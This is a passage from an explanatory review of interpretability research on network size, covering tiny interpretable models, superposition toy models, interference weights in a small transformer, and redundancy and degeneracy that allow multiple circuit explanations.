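Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, returned to lane keeping with several types of recurrent network. Each network had 19 neurons and took its input from a convolutional network, and this time every neuron connected to every other. They measured interpretability by how closely each neuron's activity followed the road. Across the types, the average correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 in simulated summer driving and from 0.32 to 0.77 in winter.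 Networks with the same number of neurons can therefore differ greatly on this measure, and a network doesn't need sparse connections to score highly.

The score is a weak test of understanding. Farsang and Grosu correlated each neuron with the network's own steering output, which follows the road. A neuron that copied the output would score a perfect 1 and reveal nothing about how the network produced it. They acknowledge that measuring interpretability is difficult, and also checked the networks' accuracy and whether the important parts of the image stayed the same when they added noise.

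### Classifying dementia with 168 parameters

A network can be readable from start to finish if its designers first give the inputs a meaning. Zanola, Tshimanga and colleagues did this in *xEEGNet* (2025) for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Their data came from 88 people: 36 with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 who were healthy. The researchers cut the recordings into 17,604 four-second windows and trained networks to assign each window to one of the three groups.

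They started from ShallowNet, an established EEG network with 34,803 parameters on this task. Its first layer has 40 filters that are supposed to pick out useful frequencies. Zanola and colleagues found that training had hardly changed these filters from their random starting values. They replaced them with seven fixed filters, one for each of seven frequency bands, most of which clinicians already use. The remaining steps of xEEGNet are simple enough to list:

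| Step | What it does | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | separates the signal into seven frequency bands | 0 |
| Combine electrodes | gives each of 19 electrodes a weight, separately for each band | 133 |
| Normalise | rescales each band | 14 |
| Measure power | squares the signal, averages it over time and takes the logarithm | 0 |
| Classify | adds up the seven powers, with a different set of weights for each group | 21 |

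Each of the 168 parameters has a clear role. The 133 electrode weights form seven maps of the scalp, and the last 21 show which bands count for or against each diagnosis. The researchers trained the network 50 times, each time dividing the people differently into training, validation and test sets. Strong theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) counted towards Alzheimer's in all 50 networks, which agrees with earlier medical findings. Alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) counted towards the healthy group in 40 networks and towards frontotemporal dementia in the other 10.

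xEEGNet's median accuracy was 53.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing. ShallowNet's median was 1.5 percentage points higher, but its mean was 0.3 points lower. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between divisions of the data, across which xEEGNet's accuracy ranged from 34.4% to 74.5%. Most of this variation came from how distinct the Alzheimer's patients in the test set were from the healthy people.

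The researchers also tried logistic regression on the power in the seven bands, without a neural network. This model needs only about two dozen coefficients, and its median was just 1.3 points below xEEGNet's. xEEGNet is therefore easy to interpret, but the signal it uses is rather weak. Zanola and colleagues conclude that the power in these bands can't separate the three groups by itself, and recommend combining EEG with other evidence, such as brain scans and cognitive tests.

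ShallowNet has about two parameters for each window in the dataset, while xEEGNet has about one for every 105 windows. ShallowNet showed signs of overfitting, since its validation error rose while its training error was still falling. But all windows from the same person are labelled with the same diagnosis, and even xEEGNet has nearly two parameters per person.

The comparison also does not rule out an advantage for much larger networks. A 170.5-million-parameter transformer called DICE-net had reached 83.3% on the easier task of telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, against 79.7% for ShallowNet. But Zanola and colleagues tested ShallowNet under stricter conditions, so the difference may not be due to size.

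### The right predictions from the wrong mechanism

These cases suggest that success requires behaviour that depends on only a few changing quantities and inputs that already have a meaning. The monkeys' choices meet both conditions. Lane keeping may also depend on only a few quantities, such as the car's position and the curve of the road, but a network must first extract them from pixels. For dementia, the researchers gave the inputs meaning by fixing the frequency bands, which also limited what the network could learn.

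*Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscience often studies "toy tasks", in which an animal chooses between two options, and that toy models may be enough for such tasks. By contrast, Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments, has more than 70 billion parameters. The essay accepts that some phenomena appear only in larger networks, such as the progression from edges to shapes to whole objects in deep image networks.

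Even when both conditions hold, a tiny network may predict behaviour well without working like the brain that produced it. For example, a brain that stores a value for each of two options can make exactly the same choices as one that stores only the difference between those values. The number of units is also an unreliable guide to how many quantities the brain tracks. Ji-An and colleagues note that their method can miss quantities that change very slowly, and can overcount when a complicated process needs extra units to represent it.

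The researchers ran several checks to address this kind of doubt. They generated artificial choices from known strategies and confirmed that the networks matched the true model's predictions, with the right number of units. They also trained a separate network to distinguish the choices of their tiny networks from those of hand-written models, then applied it to the real animals' choices to look for the newly found strategies. These checks make it more likely that the strategies are real features of the behaviour, but they can't show how neurons carry out the strategies. The researchers leave predictions of neural activity to future work.

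There is some evidence that training networks to reproduce behaviour can also reveal the mechanisms behind it. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks on a visual memory task to reproduce people's and animals' typical mistakes as well as their correct answers. The networks' internal activity showed features that other researchers had reported in recordings from macaques' brains. Mistakes help narrow down the mechanism because many mechanisms can produce the right answers, but fewer also produce the same mistakes. The match with the recordings was only qualitative, though, so other mechanisms might fit them too.

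Researchers who simplify an artificial network have an advantage, because they can look inside the original. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, started with DynaMix, a forecasting network with about 10,000 parameters. They replaced its parts with simpler ones and checked that the forecasts stayed about as good. They also measured what the parts were doing. One of them, for example, was already close to picking out the single most similar moment in the past. The simplest version they reached has one parameter, α:

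forecast = what followed the most similar past value + α × (current value − that past value)

If the current value is 5.1, and the closest past value was 5.0 and was followed by 5.4, the forecast is 5.4 + 0.1α. The model has one parameter, but it also needs the whole past series to search through, so it is not simple in every sense.

With α = 0, this model just copies what happened last time. Hemmer and colleagues found that their two-parameter version often learned to copy when trained to predict only the next step, and copying can't reproduce a chaotic system's long-run behaviour. They had to train it on long-run behaviour to recover the true dynamics. Ji-An and colleagues trained their networks to predict the next choice, so accurate predictions alone would not rule out a similar mistake.

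## What happens inside a network that has too little capacity?

Most tasks involve many more features than the one or two quantities that explained the animals' choices. A network with fewer dimensions than features can either leave out some features or represent several with the same units. In the second case, shrinking the network makes it harder to interpret.

### Five features in two dimensions

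Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard studied this shortage in a network small enough to analyse completely, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, and otherwise it is a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

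h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature's column, Wᵢ, is the direction in which the hidden layer represents it. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The network never runs short of training data, so the only shortage is of dimensions relative to features.

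A network with two hidden dimensions and five features of varying importance represented more of the features as they became sparser, meaning more often zero. When the features were always active, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the five-feature kind of solution "full" and the four-feature kind "partial", because the latter represents more features than the network has dimensions but still leaves some out.

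Two equally important features and a single hidden dimension are enough to show why sparsity matters. The network can represent one feature and always guess the average for the other, or it can use opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. Suppose it does the latter, and the first feature is 0.8 while the second is 0. The hidden number is 0.8, and the outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. If both features are 0.8, they cancel out and the network loses both. When each feature is active with probability p, the expected errors are:

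- dropping one feature: p/3 − p²/4
- opposite directions: p²/3

Sharing a dimension between two features produces less error than dropping one of them whenever p, the probability that each feature is active, is below 4/7. Sharing produces four times the error of dropping one if the features are always active, but only about a ninth if they are active 10% of the time. The best arrangement switches abruptly where the two errors are equal, and Elhage and colleagues found such sudden changes in trained networks. Sharing only helps because of the ReLU. Without it, the second output in the example would be −0.8 instead of 0, and a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

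The pentagon is harder to read. Elhage and colleagues found it when five equally important features were each active 5% of the time. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. Each feature then adds 0.309 (the cosine of 72°) to its two neighbours' readings and subtracts 0.809 from the other two. A bias of −0.309 removes the false readings in the neighbours, at a price:

| Active features (each at 1) | Their readings | False readings |
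|---|---|---|
| one | 1 − 0.309 = 0.69 | none |
| two neighbours, 72° apart | 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 each | none |
| two features 144° apart | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.12, so 0 each | 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.31 for the feature between them |

In the last case the network misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent. Trained networks make up for the low reading of a lone feature by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a lone feature reads 1, but two features 144° apart still both read 0, and the false reading grows to 0.45. Such errors add little to the average loss because they are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more active features, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

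A person who looked at the hidden layer would also have trouble. If the first feature lies along the first axis, the first hidden number is

h₁ = x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

so a value of 0.31 could mean that the second feature is fully active, or the fifth, or that the first is weakly active. A network with five hidden dimensions could copy each feature into its own unit, and anyone could read it. It would have 30 parameters, compared with 15 for the pentagon. The smaller network is easier to simulate by hand, at 20 multiplications instead of 50, but it is less decomposable, because neither of its hidden numbers means anything alone.

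### How many features fit

To measure packing in larger versions of the model, Elhage and colleagues divided the number of hidden dimensions by the sum of all the squared weights:

D* = m ÷ ‖W‖²

A represented feature has a column of length close to 1 and a dropped one has a column of length close to 0, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of represented features. D* is therefore roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, D* tended to stay at 1 and then at 1/2 as the features became sparser. At 1/2, the features were in opposite pairs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that D* was not meant as a general measure of superposition. D* works in the toy model because the researchers know what the features are.

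They also calculated a figure for each feature separately:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² ÷ Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, as expected when five features share two dimensions equally. The measured values clustered at fractions like these, including 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedrons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such regular shapes were partly specific to the toy model.

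They also found that as long as there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the larger network was just as crowded. Widening a layer therefore reduces superposition only once useful features begin to run out.

Unlike independent features, features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions in the toy networks, or to be placed side by side when there wasn't enough room. With still less room, the networks merged two such features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. Because the data influence which features share space, separately trained networks may mix the same ones, so a mixture that turns up in several networks isn't necessarily a real concept.

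There is a mathematical limit to how many features a layer can store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of dimensions needed if later layers must be able to read the features out linearly. This number grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A layer can therefore store very many features if each input uses only a few. The features still interfere with each other, which makes predictions worse, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes this interference as a major reason why larger language models predict better than smaller ones.

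### Which features have to share

Not every feature in a crowded network is hard to read. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the available dimensions as a budget and work out how training should divide it. They define the share that feature i receives as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

They call this share the feature's capacity, using the word more narrowly than when it describes a whole network. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to at most D, the number of dimensions.

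When the loss is at its minimum, moving a little capacity between features that share dimensions can't lower it further, so a little more capacity for any of these features would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if, even then, more capacity for it would reduce the loss more than the same amount given to a feature that shares. A feature gets no capacity if even its first bit would reduce the loss less than that.

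Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute something as well as store its inputs. The correct answer is a weighted sum of squares, Σvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but the network can square only D combinations of the inputs. The solution depends on kurtosis, a measure of how often a quantity takes extreme values, which is high for sparse features. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is zero 40% of the time and normally distributed otherwise has a kurtosis of 5, and in that case the best share is

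Cᵢ = 2vᵢ/λ − 1

cut off at 0 and 1, with λ chosen so that the shares add up to D. For four features with importances of 10, 3, 3 and 1, the shares are:

| Dimensions | Importance 10 | Importance 3 | Importance 3 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network mixes features only when it has two dimensions. With one or three, it also has too few dimensions for all its features, but it leaves some out instead of mixing them. Readability therefore doesn't have to rise or fall steadily with size. In the two-dimensional network, the dimension shared by two features computes (√2x₂ + √2x₃)², which equals 2x₂² + 2x₃² + 4x₂x₃. The 4x₂x₃ term is an interaction between the features that doesn't exist in the data, and someone reading the network could easily mistake it for something the network had learned.

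In this model, features never share if their kurtosis is 3 or less. Above 3, more features share as they become sparser. With a kurtosis of 5, features share if their importance is between λ/2 and λ. If they are active only 1% of the time, the range starts at about λ/150. A language model's features are mostly sparse and probably vary gradually in importance, so this account predicts a few clean features, a great many mixed ones, and others that the language model does not represent.

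### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A feature with a whole dimension to itself may still not have its own neuron. In a layer with two neurons, for example, two features can lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The features are not in superposition, but both neurons respond to both features.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues showed that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because training starts from random weights, two features may begin with their strongest connection to the same neuron. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, a penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise during training, can then keep both features on that neuron.

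Features would often share a neuron by accident. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing, so about five pairs would share a neuron. Bringing the expected number down to one would take about 5,000 neurons. Separating features by width alone therefore takes far more neurons than there are features. The effect may be weaker in practice. Features that never appear in the same input can share a neuron without raising the loss, but if they sometimes appear together, their interference raises the loss, and training can lower it by separating them.

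Lecomte and colleagues present this as a second cause of polysemantic neurons, alongside superposition. Either could produce a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but the remedies might differ. A wider layer could relieve a shortage of dimensions, while a change in the training procedure might prevent accidental polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that to establish superposition, researchers have to show they can recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions, rather than just list neurons with several meanings.

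### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on unlimited data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same toy model on limited datasets and found that what it stored depended on the number of training examples.

With few training examples, the directions assigned to the features looked disordered. But when the researchers plotted the hidden numbers for each example, the examples often formed a clean geometric arrangement. The network had stored individual data points in superposition and overfitted. With many examples, it stored features in superposition and did well on new data. Between the two regimes, its test error followed double descent, which Belkin and colleagues and Morris and colleagues found in other networks. In its summary, Anthropic calls the work very preliminary.

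Memorisation suits superposition because two training examples are never present at once, so they can't interfere with each other. A feature that identifies a single example, such as "this is example 17", is also about as sparse as a feature can be. A network can store both single examples and general features. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author says this happened in an extension by Adam Jermyn in which some of the data were repeated.

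A network's capacity can be measured against the number of training examples or the number of underlying features, and the two measures are easy to confuse. On the small datasets, the network had enough parameters to memorise its examples but too few dimensions to represent the features behind them. A researcher looking only for features would have concluded that the network was unreadable, although its structure was simple. Jermyn's mixed case may be the closest to large language models, because some passages occur many times in their training text.

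### Interference in a trained transformer

Researchers invented the features in the toy models. The features of real language are less certain, but the tokens at a transformer's input and output have known meanings. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses these known meanings to look for the effects of crowding in a transformer that Anthropic trained on English text and computer code.

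The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and 2.9 million parameters. It trained on about 98 million tokens, or 34 per parameter. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million possible pairs of current and next tokens. Multiplying the weights that write a token into the residual stream by the weights that read predictions out of it gives one number for each pair, called a virtual weight. It is the direct effect of the current token on the model's score for the next token. Only about 2.1 million parameters determine all 16.8 million virtual weights, so training can't set each one independently, and some will have values that serve no purpose.

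In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. None of the three paths through the model gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention heads "ely", and the MLP layer "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly high.

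Turner and colleagues call "IN"→"utions" an interference weight, meaning a connection that is useless or harmful and exists because of the compression. They used two measures to find such weights. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that leads directly from one token to another,

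effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is 1 when the source token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to the target. If the other paths keep p close to zero, even a large weight has almost no effect. At p = 0.0001, a weight has about 2,500 times less effect than an equally large one at p = 0.5. The effectiveness of "IN"→"utions" was about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

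To extend this to the whole model, the researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the layer's output using a dictionary of 4,096 features, most of them inactive at any time. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in a similar way. The researchers then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned the 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

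Many of these weights did very little. The full model's loss on unseen text was 3.38 nats, and removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07, but that still left about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1%, about as many as the original model had parameters, damaged the predictions badly.

A better way to choose weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would be more than 150 million across the model. An estimated 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Harmful weights were common but weak, and their total harm in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total help.

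The "IN"→"utions" weight is strong evidence that interference occurs in real transformers, because it connects two tokens and doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. The counts are less certain. Turner and colleagues say some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, and they suspect the same model would need fewer connections if someone described it in better units, for example by grouping tokens into languages or parts of speech. Interference is still a practical problem for anyone reading the weights directly, because some large weights were useful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the components of Chinese characters, and size alone did not distinguish them from interference.

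### Are the neurons compressed too?

The interference in Anthropic's model arises because everything passes through a narrow residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the MLP neurons are less crowded. In well-trained networks at or close to full capacity, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She gives four reasons.

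One objection to superposition everywhere is that it would create too much noise. Interference is tolerable when a network only has to store features, but if every layer also computed in superposition, each would add errors to those it received. A toy model seemed to counter this objection by computing 100 ReLU functions with just 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed that mixing. Other small networks do compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to calculate absolute values this way, and *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a hand-built network that uses it to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. These examples show that a small network can compute in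 superposition on one task, but not whether the noise would be tolerable across many layers.

Linsefors also argues that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In the one-layer transformer, for example, the residual stream has 256 dimensions, which must carry the identity of any of 4,096 tokens, the position, and the output of both the attention heads and 1,024 neurons. In a deeper model, the same stream must carry the output of every layer.

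Her third reason is that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. The pentagon network corrected some of its errors with a negative bias, but the bias also weakened the true readings and didn't help when two distant features were active. A network could use extra neurons to remove the noise, but those neurons would then be unavailable for other work.

The fourth reason is that VPD, a method for splitting a network's weights into simpler components, found fewer active components than neurons in MLP layers. If the layers performed more separate computations than they have neurons, one would expect VPD to find more components than neurons. This evidence depends on VPD's accuracy, since VPD would also give a low count if it missed rare components or merged several into one.

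Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, but different combinations of the same neurons could store many facts without any neuron having to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report results that suggest this explanation in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

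Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron is active for both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle, although it looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This fits Linsefors's view, as does the claim in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that vision networks with too few neurons learn coarser concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones.

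If Linsefors is right, researchers could use neurons as the basic parts of an explanation even in a crowded network. They would still need to work out which connections between the neurons matter, because those connections run through the compressed residual stream and are subject to the same interference as "IN"→"utions".

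## Does surplus capacity hide how a network works?

A network with plenty of units for its task doesn't need to represent several features in the same unit, which might make it easier to interpret than a smaller network. But spare parameters also mean that many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs and several parts of the network can do the same job, so an explanation that passes every test may be one of many that do.

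### One neuron split in two

Take a hidden neuron with activation h and an outgoing weight of 1, so that it adds h to the output. Replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights as the original, and give them outgoing weights of a and 1 − a. Together they add

a × h + (1 − a) × h = h

The output is the same for every value of a, but ablating the copies one at a time gives very different results:

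| a | Both copies | Without the first | Without the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | h | ½h | ½h |
| 1 | h | 0 | h |
| 3 | h | −2h | 3h |

When a = ½, the two copies appear to contribute equally. When a = 1, the second appears useless, and when a = 3, it appears to counteract the first. Training could stop at any of these values, and the network would compute the same function.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls a network degenerate if many different choices of parameters implement the same function. Some degeneracy comes from the network's design. An attention head passes information through two weight matrices in a row, and only their product affects the output, just as multiplying by 2 and then 3 is the same as multiplying by 1 and then 6. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by studying the product.

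Training can create other cases, which are harder to notice because they depend on the data. If one neuron's activation is always twice another's, the next layer can shift weight between them without changing anything. If later layers use only the sum of two activations, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Two ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs also leave some weights free. For example, if the input x is always positive, two neurons with positive incoming weights w₁ and w₂ and outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ give

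output = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)x

There are four parameters, but only the number in brackets matters.

Bushnaq and colleagues would give this network an effective parameter count, N_eff, of 1. To define the count in general, they consider the volume V(ε) of parameter settings whose outputs differ from the network's by less than ε, measured as an average squared difference. In simple cases,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^(N_eff/2)

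so each parameter that matters makes the volume shrink faster as ε falls, while a free parameter has no effect on the rate. How to choose ε, which sets how different two functions may be and still count as the same, is an open problem.

According to singular learning theory, the mathematical theory behind this measure, learning favours more degenerate solutions, and these tend to do better on new data. The theory needs extending before it applies to real networks, which rarely reach the lowest possible loss. If its conclusions hold for those networks, the freedom that makes their weights hard to read goes together with good performance, and further training won't necessarily remove that freedom.

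### When either part is enough

A network can also contain two different computations that reach the same answer. Suppose a language model is choosing between two tokens, and two separate parts each add 6 to the right token's score. The last step converts the difference in scores, d, into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). The right token's probability is then 99.999% with both parts, 99.75% with one, and 50% with neither. A researcher who ablates one part at a time will see almost no change and may conclude that neither matters.

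Ablating parts in pairs would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly with group size. A 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family has 384 attention heads, which make 73,536 pairs and more than nine million groups of three.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier findings of redundancy in language models. When researchers ablate an important attention head, backup heads can contribute more to make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. Wang and colleagues had already seen similar backup heads in the circuit that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names in a sentence. Dutta and colleagues found several pathways in the larger Llama-2 7B that write the same answer at once, each drawing on a different part of the text.

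Self-repair is harder to deal with than plain duplication because ablating a component changes what the rest of the network does. If a head adds 4 to the right answer's score, and backup heads add 3 more once it is removed, the score falls by only 1. The experiment then measures the head's contribution minus the compensation.

### How many explanations fit one network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained one network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, or 25 parameters if every neuron has a bias.

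They listed every possible sub-network, ran each one by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A single neuron can often be read in more than one way. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four possible cases. If everything above 0 counts as "true", the neuron is an OR gate, but if only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

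Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. To test a match, they changed the step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

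The researchers repeated this with other logic gates and with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The widest networks had only about 51 parameters.

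The growth might come from surplus capacity, or simply from having more parts to combine. A second experiment helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers kept the hidden layers at three neurons and trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then did not change significantly. Since network size stayed the same, this suggests that unused capacity does allow more explanations.

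A sub-network can compute XOR by itself without being the part the full network relies on, so some of these explanations are probably wrong, and a stricter test might exclude them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also point out that having a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

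### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Researchers can extract circuits from a language model repeatedly and compare them, although nobody can list every circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model had to produce the target word next.

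The extraction algorithm goes through the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time and removes any whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. In the largest model, it kept about 2,100 of 80,581 connections. The researchers ran it three times on words from each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits in total.

The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and used different connections. This does not establish that the mechanisms were separate, because connections that appeared in only one frequency band's circuit also helped with words from other bands. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits, which redundancy can explain. If either of two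 connections is enough, the algorithm can remove one but must then keep the other, and a small difference in the data can determine which.

The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the transformers used different parts for each rule. The same comparison detected this difference. It would be less likely to detect differences between features inside one component, but the researchers did not test this.

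When testing circuits, many studies keep every outgoing connection of the circuits' components instead of only the connections that the algorithm selected. Doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid that different sets of connections could perform the same task.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual neurons, following an example in Cammarata's essay on readable neurons. In that example, removing 18 neurons changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To answer the riddle, the model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then say who killed his father.

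In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each two-step question. He replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. Often just a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so.

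Finding two separate subsets of neurons that can each change the answer doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so any subset with a large enough combined effect could change the answer. If effects add exactly, two separate subsets can each do this only when the whole group's effect is more than twice what is needed. Such subsets should therefore be more common when the original answer has a narrow lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a narrow lead, but in only 4 of 13 with a wide one. Yavuz chose the line between narrow and wide after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

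Another of his experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without holding the relevant information. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant, so there was no sign that the neurons stored anything specific to Paris.

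Different circuits are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. A better test is whether each circuit works in the conditions where researchers found the other.

### Why not train the small network?

Gradient descent often fails to train networks that have just enough capacity for their task, so it is hard to avoid any problems that surplus capacity causes by training a smaller network. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) trained "student" networks to copy a "teacher" with four inputs and four hidden neurons. None of 20 students with four hidden neurons copied it exactly, although four were enough to do so. Larger students got close much more reliably. Similarly, researchers have known since the 1980s that two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, but that gradient descent finds a solution more easily with more.

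The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin put forward in 2018, offers one explanation of why large networks train well. They trained a large network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their original random values and trained it again. The pruned network could learn about as well as the full one, but it did worse if they gave it new random values. On this view, a large network contains many possible subnetworks, a few of which happen to start with weights that train well, and a larger network is more likely to contain one of these.

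*The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) also describes a stronger version, in which a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training. Other researchers have proved this under certain assumptions. In both versions, a good small network exists, but the way to find it is to start with a large one.

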